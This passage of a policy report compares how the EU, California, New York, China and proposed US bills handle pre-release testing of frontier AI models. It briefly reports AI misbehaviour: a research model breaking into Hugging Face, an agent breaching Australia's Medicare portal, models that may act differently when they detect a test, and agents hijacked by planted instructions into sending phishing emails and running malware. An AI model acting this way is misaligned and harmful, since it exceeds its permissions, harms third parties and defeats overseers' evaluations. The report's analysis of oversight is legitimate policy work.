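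The report is due by the day of release, but a company acting in good faith can send a shorter interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. If the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from the first section, released it on 22 October, the full report could arrive as late as 12 November. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so Heron could be on sale for three weeks before officials saw the detailed results.

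Signatories must also have qualified outside evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one and does not outperform it on relevant benchmarks by more than a negligible amount. This suits a cheaper version of an existing model, and a developer could hardly use it for a new model that sets benchmark records. The second is for a company that searches early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still finds no qualified evaluator. The company may then proceed without one, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Companies may use this exception fairly often, because there are so few experienced evaluators.

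The first draft of the code went further, providing for independent experts, "such as" the AI Office itself, to test models before deployment, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The final version does not give the AI Office this role.

The rules are weak on internal deployment. The code calls for lighter tests at various stages of development, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI's research model that broke into Hugging Face was never meant for release, so the Act may not have covered it at all.

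### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission's main powers apply whether or not a company has signed the code. Under *Article 92* of the Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. An alert from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts can prompt an evaluation. The Commission can demand access to the model for the evaluation and set a deadline.

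Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, that access can include the model's weights, the computers that run it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also require the company to switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. Britain's AI Security Institute has to ask for such terms, and OpenAI did not give its embedded assessors access this broad.

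The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It has to consider whether they have had contracts with the developer, or with any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. This sensibly guards against the conflicts of interest that arise in embedded assessment. But most people who know how to test frontier models have worked with the companies that make them, so the Commission may have to choose between independence and experience.

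If an evaluation raises a serious concern, the Commission can request safeguards under *Article 93* or ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that ignores such a request can be fined. The July regulation also lets the Commission order a company to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act. A company might argue in court that the Commission cannot give itself this power in a procedural regulation, because the Act's own articles on these models do not mention emergency orders.

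The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusing access to a model, but the European Commission's *Article 101* applies the 3% maximum to that breach as well as all others. Christoph calculates that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not seem to have fined a frontier developer or ordered one to withdraw a model. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. Four months is a short time for a European regulator. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against several large platforms soon after the EU's Digital Services Act began to apply to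 them, but fined none in the first year.

Staffing could slow enforcement further. The AI Office started with a 36-person team, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had recommended 100 people for the AI safety unit alone, and cited Britain's institute as a model for hiring them.

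### How the EU got access to Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos models were an early test of these powers for the EU. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it to selected organisations, none of which was an EU body. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. The Commission had by then held four or five meetings with the company, according to a spokesperson quoted in The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, but it could not yet compel Anthropic to do anything. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes the Commission warning that once the AI Office's powers began in August, it would make sure to get access if it needed to.

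On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU agency ENISA would join Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for early users. Within two weeks, the US government had restricted exports of Anthropic's most capable models. Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reports that some early testers, including the American company Cisco, kept their access to the preview version, but ENISA was cut off. Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reports the Commission's complaint that the controls "should not be discriminatory". MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports that on 1 July, the day the US lifted the controls, the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's offer had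 still not led to effective access.

On 10 September, the Commission said that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Anthropic had released the model to selected partners three months earlier, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had received within about a week of the model's release on 3 September.

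It is hard to tell how much the law helped. Anthropic's offer led to nothing for most of the summer, and then ENISA got access less than six weeks after the Commission's powers took effect. But the end of the US export controls could also explain the timing, if the two sides needed a few weeks to arrange secure access. The Commission has not said whether pressure made the difference, and there is no public sign that it used Article 92. A legal order is not always necessary, since OpenAI offered the EU access to an earlier model in May, before anyone could force it to.

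The law probably strengthened the Commission's position with a less willing company. Before August, the Commission had to take whatever Anthropic offered. After that, if talks failed, it could set a deadline, demand the same access as employees and threaten a large fine. A formal request could also have specified which version of the model to hand over. According to The Next Web, neither side has said which version ENISA received, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model's safeguards were on.

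Anthropic might still have disputed that the Act covered Mythos 5, because the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market and the company never released Mythos 5 generally. The export controls were a bigger obstacle for the Commission. If American law forbids Anthropic to share a model, the Commission can fine the company but still won't get the model. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, complained in June that the EU was "queuing" for access to a threat to its own infrastructure, and that the United States could block that access overnight.

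Even a faster handover would not have counted as an assessment before release. Article 92 does not require the AI Office to test a model before its developer sells it.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set danger thresholds, use outside assessors and manage the risks of internal use. But they choose the thresholds themselves, and they can comply without hiring an outside assessor for a particular model.

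By the time it releases a new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. AGORA's text of *California SB 53* (2025) defines a release as making the model available to a third party for use. Sharing a model with a few trusted partners for their use would therefore count, although tests tied to general release would miss it. Giving the model to an outside team mainly for evaluation does not count.

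SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Summaries are normally due every three months, but a company can propose a different "reasonable schedule". The public cannot see them.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the definition depends on death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face fell far short of this. It might have counted under a clause on models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could probably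 have argued that it did not have to report the incident.

New York's RAISE Act will be similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and a much-amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought the law into line with California's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework and report incidents (Davis Polk, *New York joins California*, 2026). They will also have to file a disclosure statement with a state office or pay $1,000 for each day they fail to (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*). The main difference from California's law is that New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, so the law could become stricter without another vote.

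The penalties in both states are small for companies of this size. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts California's maximum at $1 million per violation. New York's amendments cut its maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In either state, a first violation would cost a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest covered by the main duties, at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. For Alphabet, the EU's maximum penalty would be more than 9,000 times as large as a $1 million fine. The fine alone would not stop a large developer from releasing an important model, although a prosecutor could allege several violations at once and a lawsuit would attract bad publicity.

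Neither law gives officials an express power to demand access to a model or to block its release.

### China

China is the only one of the four to review a product before the public can use it. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator before it offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion, which covers practically every general chatbot. The company can carry out the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. The Cyberspace Administration of China and its local offices then review the results, and in practice they also try out the service. The process is officially called "filing", but it works much like licensing because a company that fails the review can't launch.

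A technical document issued in February 2024 describes the assessment. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. It draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company also asks at least 300 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The list of risks begins with political content, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, followed by discrimination, commercial violations and breaches of privacy. Under the document, companies should also watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it sets no test for these abilities.

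China has the strongest power to stop a release but uses it mostly to control the content models produce. A model could score very well on the assessment and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. The measures also exempt research and internal use that does not offer a service to the public in mainland China.

Officials can require a company to explain its training data and algorithms, and can order it to suspend a service. The measures set no fines and refer to other laws for penalties. The largest fine in those laws, 50 million yuan or 5% of a year's turnover, is for serious violations of personal data rules, so it would not normally apply to a company that only skipped the assessment.

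### Where the law still relies on the company

| | EU | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2023 |
| Who assesses before release | The developer, usually with an outside evaluator if it has signed the code | The developer | The developer | The developer or a firm it hires, then the regulator |
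| Who sees the results | The AI Office | The public, in summary | The public and a state office, in part | The regulator |
| Power to demand access | Yes | None stated | None stated | Yes |
| Power to stop a release | In an emergency, if the company appears to have broken the Act | None stated | None stated | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Suspension of the service, with fines under other laws |

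California law, and soon New York's, mostly requires developers to publish a policy and follow it. This is still an improvement on the Seoul commitments. Google took five months to say whether Britain's institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. SB 53 would have required it to describe the involvement of outside evaluators by the day of release, and would have prohibited materially false statements about the risks.

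But a law of this kind is only as strict as the company's own policy, and the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks is hard to breach. A company can also weaken its policy. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic gave up its general commitment to pause in February 2026. The law required Anthropic to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, which it did, but the law did not require it to keep the commitment.

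The EU's law depends less on the company's own standards, because the AI Office can disagree with a Model Report, run its own tests and eventually have the model withdrawn. In practice, the difference will depend on how often the Office uses these powers. If 36 people spend most of their time reading reports, European law will work much like California's, except that the regulator will be better informed and the possible fine much larger.

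### Three bills in Congress and Amodei's outline

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals that would go further than the state laws. Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

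In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His proposal overlaps with the bills but gives more attention to what happens before release.

| Proposal | Testing | Power to block | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Government evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Government can block dangerous models | Revised proposal from Representative Lori Trahan |
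| MONITOR Act | Government evaluations | An advanced model needs approval before release | Proposal from Senator Adam Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Government can block dangerous models and limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Amodei's outline | Compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies | Government can block risky training | Essay |

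The MONITOR Act would make the largest change to the ordinary release of a model, because developers would need approval first. If a regulator only has the power to block, a model goes on sale unless officials act in time. Requiring approval keeps the model off the market until officials finish their review, which is safer when they are slow but also delays the release. The existing testing centre would need far more money and staff to approve every advanced model without long delays. The Act would also reverse the administration's position, since the executive order of June 2026 expressly ruled out a compulsory licence.

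Approval before release would not have covered the research model behind the break-in at Hugging Face. The SAFE AI Act and Amodei's outline are better suited to this problem. Evaluators inside the company could have seen the warning signs in May, and under Amodei's plan the government could have stopped risky training. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, giving them a financial reason to monitor their tests properly.

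Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Models' hacking abilities have improved so quickly that the models evaluators eventually examined might be very different from those Congress had in mind.

Amodei also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one, so that it can be tested before any dangerous behaviour influences its successor. On the schedule Britain's institute has described, 60 days would be enough even for the deepest tests. Amodei opposes a general pause, and the plan would let development continue between waits.

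### The charge of regulatory capture

Trump's adviser David Sacks, who had praised the White House accord, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's leading companies shape regulation to suit themselves. Anthropic can pay lawyers and evaluators and withstand a 90-day delay, while a new competitor might not be able to. If officials also relied on Anthropic's staff for advice on what counts as dangerous, the rules might favour its methods.

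One answer is to apply the rules only to large companies, as California and New York do. A start-up with no revenue is exempt from most of their requirements. But the EU's experience with a compute threshold gives Sacks's objection some support. The experts behind the code's safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could meet the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years. A rule written for the largest developers could therefore come to cover much smaller ones unless officials keep revising it. A threshold based on revenue is less likely to have this problem.

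Amodei's plan would also have a drawback for Anthropic. The company with the strongest model would be the first to wait, and its rivals could use the time to catch up. The plan is therefore an odd way to protect a lead, though it could still protect the leading companies as a group from those further behind.

The voluntary system is also open to capture by the largest developers. They commented on the government's unpublished testing framework and, under the accord that Sacks praised, will help set the standards for their own audits. Congress would at least have to debate a law in public, and smaller companies could object before it passed.

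Sacks's objection is strongest against a licensing system in which officials have wide discretion and depend on the leading developers for expertise. It is much weaker against a duty to publish test results or report a break-in, which would cost a small company little and would not let a large one keep competitors out. Amodei's plan includes licensing-style powers, so its effect on competition would depend heavily on who wrote the technical standards and whether the regulator could afford its own experts.

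## Should a company's host government be its assessor?

A law can require a company to have its models assessed without settling which government should assess them. The United States is the obvious candidate for most frontier developers because they are headquartered there. A host government can learn things about a model that other assessors can't, and can act on them more forcefully, but it also has its own reasons to prefer some findings over others.

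### What a host can offer

The usual argument for making the host government the assessor starts with its access to secret knowledge. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios article, describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the best models and cope with a sudden crisis in encryption. Tens of thousands of people work at the Maryland compound that houses its headquarters, and some of their tools have long been highly classified. METR has nothing comparable. If Heron, the imaginary model from the first section, proposed a new attack on a military radio, only people who knew how the radio worked could judge whether the attack would succeed.

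But this mainly supports having a government as assessor, and gives little reason to prefer the host to a capable ally. UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), the minister's statement on Britain's renaming of AISI in February 2025, listed a defence laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre among the institute's partners. A country with such bodies can assess much the same dangers, though it will know less about weak points in American systems.

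Jurisdiction is a clearer advantage of the host government. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most capable models, which no other government could have done. Two weeks later it let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). By mid-July the administration was deciding which companies and other organizations could use the newest frontier models, a choice developers had previously made, according to two people who spoke to CNBC, whose story appears in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). VandeHei adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased ones.

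If this is right, an American assessment can have consequences that a British one can't. The European Commission can fine an American company or have its model withdrawn from Europe, but only the United States can readily keep the model from almost everyone. Nobody outside the process can see how officials use this power. VandeHei names none of the rejected models and likens the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases, which would make it hard for a company to appeal against a rejection.

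Hosts also have secure facilities. Sending an unreleased model abroad creates one more place from which someone could steal it, though the risk is smaller if foreign testers can query the model while its weights stay on the developer's servers. But some test questions are themselves secret, such as whether a model's design for part of a nuclear weapon would work. Testers can't send those to a commercial server, so they need the model in a classified building, which a company will probably find easier to arrange in its own country.

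The last argument is that companies are more willing to confide in their own government. American developers did tell US officials first about the encryption weaknesses described below. This may be partly prudence, since a company has good reason to inform officials who can cut it off from its customers. Companies also share with other governments when they get something useful in return. For example, Anthropic gave AISI prototypes of its filters, although Britain had no power to demand them.

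### The American tests of Chinese models

A host government also wants its own companies to beat foreign competitors. The best evidence on whether this affects its assessments comes from the US testing centre, CAISI, which published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the centre compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, including public ones and private ones it had built with universities and other agencies.

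The American models did better on almost everything. The largest gaps in ability were in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The security gaps were much larger. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were about 12 times as likely as American ones to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

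These findings are probably sound. Small choices of method are unlikely to explain the difference between 94% and 8%, and researchers elsewhere can download DeepSeek's models and try similar attacks. The centre's national interest shows more in what it chose to measure and how it presented the results. It counted how often each model repeated misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party, and found that DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. The published findings include no matching count of misleading claims that favour the US government, on which American models might have done worse.

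The centre also announced that DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable American ones. In support, it said that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. That comparison is useful, but a single model is weak support for a claim about American models in general.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, drew a broader conclusion from the report, saying it made clear that "American AI dominates" and showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His statement appeared in the same announcement as the test results, but it is closer to an advertisement than to general security advice, because a British hospital that uses an American model is also relying on foreign AI.

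The centre has treated American models differently. It published two joint reports with AISI in 2024, but in the month of the DeepSeek evaluation it left OpenAI and Anthropic to give the details of the flaws in their own products. The GLM-5.2 assessment on its website, from about the time it largely stopped publishing, also concerns a Chinese model. President Trump's AI Action Plan helps explain the pattern. The plan asks the centre to assess both American and foreign systems, but the only instruction to publish that NIST mentions concerns the Chinese ones.

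It made sense for the centre to handle new flaws in American products privately at first. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given it access and could repair a flaw before attackers heard of it. DeepSeek's models were already in circulation, and no later repair could reach the copies that people had downloaded. But that doesn't explain why the centre couldn't publish more once the American companies had made their repairs, given that it was willing to publish their models' 8% alongside DeepSeek's 94%.

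Selective publication can mislead even if every number is correct. A customer in Brazil or India who relied on the centre's publications would learn a good deal about the dangers of DeepSeek and very little about those of the American models on sale in late 2026. None of this suggests that the centre falsified a result.

Britain presents AISI's remit in more neutral terms. In the 2025 statement, the government promised to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed" and to share the research with allies. That promise is easier for Britain to keep because it has fewer frontier developers to protect. Britain still has a stake in the industry, since the same statement opened with a plan to build one of the world's biggest clusters of AI companies. Being a host also didn't guarantee Britain early access, as Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro showed.

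### The host as customer

Governments also buy from the companies they assess. This can make an assessor stricter, because a buyer wants a reliable product, but it can also make an assessor less strict. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons, one part of the government objected to a safeguard while another part was testing safeguards.

An assessor could stay out of such a quarrel if it were well insulated from the rest of the government. The American centre lacks that insulation, as its officials now report informally to a White House office. There is no public evidence that the dispute changed a test result. But a company has reason to worry about its next assessment if it has fallen out with its largest government customer, and to hope for a lenient one if they are on good terms.

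### Britain needs permission from Washington too

AISI's record shows that a government can do serious work on models from companies it doesn't host. It has tested American models before release since 2024 and published unflattering results about several of them. The events of September 2026 showed how easily AISI could lose access to them.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. The stated aim was to make American systems secure before sharing the models with partners. A senior official said that the developers were "American companies" and that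 this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

That last claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's testing of OpenAI's Astra model around the beginning of September, though the US review of Astra may have finished by then. Still, the request makes Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI look less like the company's own choice. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) states that Anthropic restricted AISI's access after the request. But it dates the request to late September, and Jones had reported on 9 September that AISI had not received the model. Either officials made the request earlier than the press realised, or Anthropic withheld the model before anyone asked.

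Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the affected models included Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. AISI could presumably use the public versions after that, like any customer, but the safeguards would have been on and it was too late to influence the releases. A host government can therefore make foreign testing much less useful by delaying it a few weeks, without forbidding it.

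The White House made a request, not a legal order, and Kommersant, citing Politico, reports that the companies did not object. It also quotes Trump's view that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision (cited in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). AISI later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) called the change a big win for Britain but expected a fight over its plans to push for international regulation.

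Britain had been through something similar in June, when Downing Street lobbied the White House for an exemption from the ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models (Ingham, 2026, *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*). AISI evidently needs the consent of both the company and its host government. A British testing law could remove the need for the company's consent for models on sale in Britain, but not the need for the host government's.

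The American argument for seeing new models first has some merit. If a model is very good at finding flaws in software, the first government to see it can start repairs before attackers get the model. But the benefit goes mostly to that government's own citizens. Suppose American officials receive the Heron model 51 days before its worldwide release. American water companies could use that time to repair the flaws it finds. A Dutch water company would not have that time unless American officials chose to warn it, and attackers everywhere would get Heron on the day of release.

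American officials answer to American voters, so nobody should expect them to give the Dutch company equal weight. But American models can also cause harm abroad. Australia learned months late that an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare portal. Letting AISI test at the same time as the Americans would reduce this problem without delaying either country's tests. It would slightly increase the risk of a leak, but the administration hasn't publicly explained why that risk justified making a close ally wait.

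### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so software patches cannot remove them and the affected methods must be replaced. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

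By then the US government had known for months. VandeHei reports that, in conversations that began in the summer, at least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) told the NSA and the testing centre that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

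| Date in 2026 | What became public |
|---|---|
| 28 July | Anthropic publishes attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened form of a common cipher |
| 2 December | US agencies announce that AI companies have disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use |
| 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirms the discovery |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI identify themselves and withhold their methods |
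| 6 December | Axios reports the request to pause |
| 8 December | The NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause |

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described its attacks openly, perhaps because they affected no system in use. When a later discovery did affect such systems, the companies consulted the government on what to disclose and when.

The episode shows how quickly information can reach a host government. The companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly, and no public law seems to have required them to. Officials didn't have to negotiate access or persuade anyone that the matter was serious. According to VandeHei, the NSA then warned the public sooner than the companies had expected. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency's guidance told operators of sensitive networks to find and remove several encryption methods,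 including some that websites widely use. A foreign government or an international body could hardly have learned of the problem earlier.

The public learned much later. Even if the companies first approached officials on the last day of summer, about ten weeks passed before the warning of 2 December. The companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was. Some delay was sensible, because other countries' codebreakers would learn from an announcement that there is something to find. Replacing encryption also takes years, so a few weeks matter less. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own deadline forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. But an organisation that chose a new security system in October did so without information that the NSA had.

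The warnings were confusing. On 2 December, three US agencies said jointly that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA separately called them a "significant threat" to encryption, according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). The two statements are compatible, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) says even security experts struggled to tell how bad the problem was. It describes the statements of 5 December as a coordinated attempt by the companies and the administration to calm people down.

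The NSA has an unusually direct conflict of interest because it both protects American secrets and reads other countries'. A weakness in encryption helps it read those secrets for as long as foreign targets keep using the affected methods. The reported request for a pause fits a protective motive, because some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work. It would also suit an agency that wanted few others to have the attack. On 8 December the NSA said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The public has no way to tell which of these accounts is right.

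The NSA publicly urged replacing the affected encryption, which it would not have done if it cared only about exploiting the weakness. But it addressed its most urgent advice to the operators of America's own classified and military networks, and US officials did not say publicly what had been discovered. Foreign operators know that something is wrong but may have to guess which of their systems to replace first.

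Whether a pause would have made people safer depends mostly on how far behind other researchers are. If Chinese laboratories need two more years to find the same weaknesses, a pause in America could give defenders most of that time to upgrade, provided nobody stole the existing work. If they need two months, a pause would achieve little and leave defenders knowing less. Anthropic and OpenAI take the second view and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries. Both companies have a commercial interest in continuing, but they are right that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing such research.

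The government also had both commercial and security aims. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, wrote that cooperation between the companies and the government was essential to "America's commercial leadership and our national security". An assessor with both aims will find some decisions easy, because a secure product is good for exports. Decisions will be harder when candour would damage confidence in American technology. The two companies and the government that reassured the public in December all had something to lose from a panic. Their reassurance could still be correct, but their interest in avoiding a panic makes an independent check valuable.

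Britain provided something close to one. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and that there was no immediate threat. But the centre had heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Whitehouse referred questions to the NSA about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret. It is unclear whether British specialists had reproduced the result or relied on the American account.

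Britain, an ally with a long intelligence partnership, therefore got a briefing and could tell its public that about 70% of British internet traffic already used the newer kind of encryption. The public does not know which other governments received the same information. A country outside such partnerships has to trust the host government, even though its own banks may use the same cryptography.

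### Sharing the work among governments

The evidence favours using the host government for work that needs its secret information and legal authority. It gives much weaker support for making the host the only assessor or relying on it to inform everyone else. Several arrangements could spread the work more widely, but each lacks something important.

| Arrangement | What exists already | What it still needs |
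|---|---|---|
| Joint tests | British and American tests of the same models since 2024 | Access that the host can't suspend, and a right for each government to publish |
| Network of institutes | Shared guidance on testing methods | Assured access to unreleased models |
| Mutual recognition | Examples in other industries, such as aviation | Common tests and thresholds, and full reports for the governments relying on them |
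| International inspectorate | Proposals based on nuclear inspections | A treaty, a reliable way to measure compliance, and American and Chinese consent |

Joint testing is the most practical option because Britain and the United States have already done it. The host contributes classified knowledge, and a partner that has seen the same evidence can object if the host plays down a finding. This check works only if the partner may publish its own conclusions. More seriously, the two governments' 2024 agreement did not stop the White House in 2026 from asking companies to exclude AISI. A stronger agreement would commit both governments to starting their tests on the same day, with stated grounds for any exception.

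A wider group of governments already cooperates through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, which began as a network of AI safety institutes. Its members include Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and the EU. According to NIST, the network has published a list of key practices and open questions on measuring and evaluating AI. This work is worthwhile because a Japanese test result is of little use in Canada if the two countries measure different things. But agreeing on methods doesn't give members access to unreleased models. Most members host no leading developer, so they would depend on American companies, and in practice on the American government, for that access.

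Under mutual recognition, governments accept one another's assessments instead of repeating them. Developers would like this because a single test could satisfy many countries. Aviation shows both the appeal and the danger. Regulators around the world largely relied on American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes then crashed, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before Boeing's host government, the United States, did. European regulators reviewed it themselves before letting it fly again.

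For AI, mutual recognition would make the host's assessment more important, because fewer governments would check it. Mutual recognition would also be premature. The American threshold for hacking ability is classified, so a foreign government can't know what it means for a model to fall below it. Britain has no agreed thresholds, and China's compulsory assessment mostly concerns political content.

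The most ambitious alternative is an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Belfield (2024) sets out a detailed version in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Countries would regulate their own developers, and an International AI Agency would harmonise those rules and monitor compliance. It would also promote research and help share the benefits of AI, to give countries a reason to join. A separate agreement would allow only compliant countries to import the most advanced chips.

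Belfield's case rests on the physical scale of frontier training, which requires huge data centres and chips from a very concentrated supply chain. Many steps in that chain have only one to three companies, while the nuclear-related goods under international export controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Inspectors could therefore monitor the hardware. In one proposed method, an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, which protects the developer's secrets.

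Under this scheme, an inspectorate could know about a large model that its developer never meant to sell, such as the one that broke into Hugging Face, which tests tied to release would miss. But judging a model is much harder than counting chips. A nuclear inspector can weigh uranium, while AI testers still struggle to tell whether a model behaved well only because it detected signs of a test. Belfield also acknowledges that the scheme would make much less sense if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, reduced the need for giant data centres.

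Another weakness of the nuclear precedent is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't oblige the five recognised nuclear powers to open all their facilities to inspectors. An AI inspectorate with a similar exemption would leave out the United States and China, which host most of the developers it would need to inspect. Restricting chips would put little pressure on the United States, which already uses export controls to decide who else may buy them. Trump's remark about "globalist" organisations suggests that his administration would refuse inspections.

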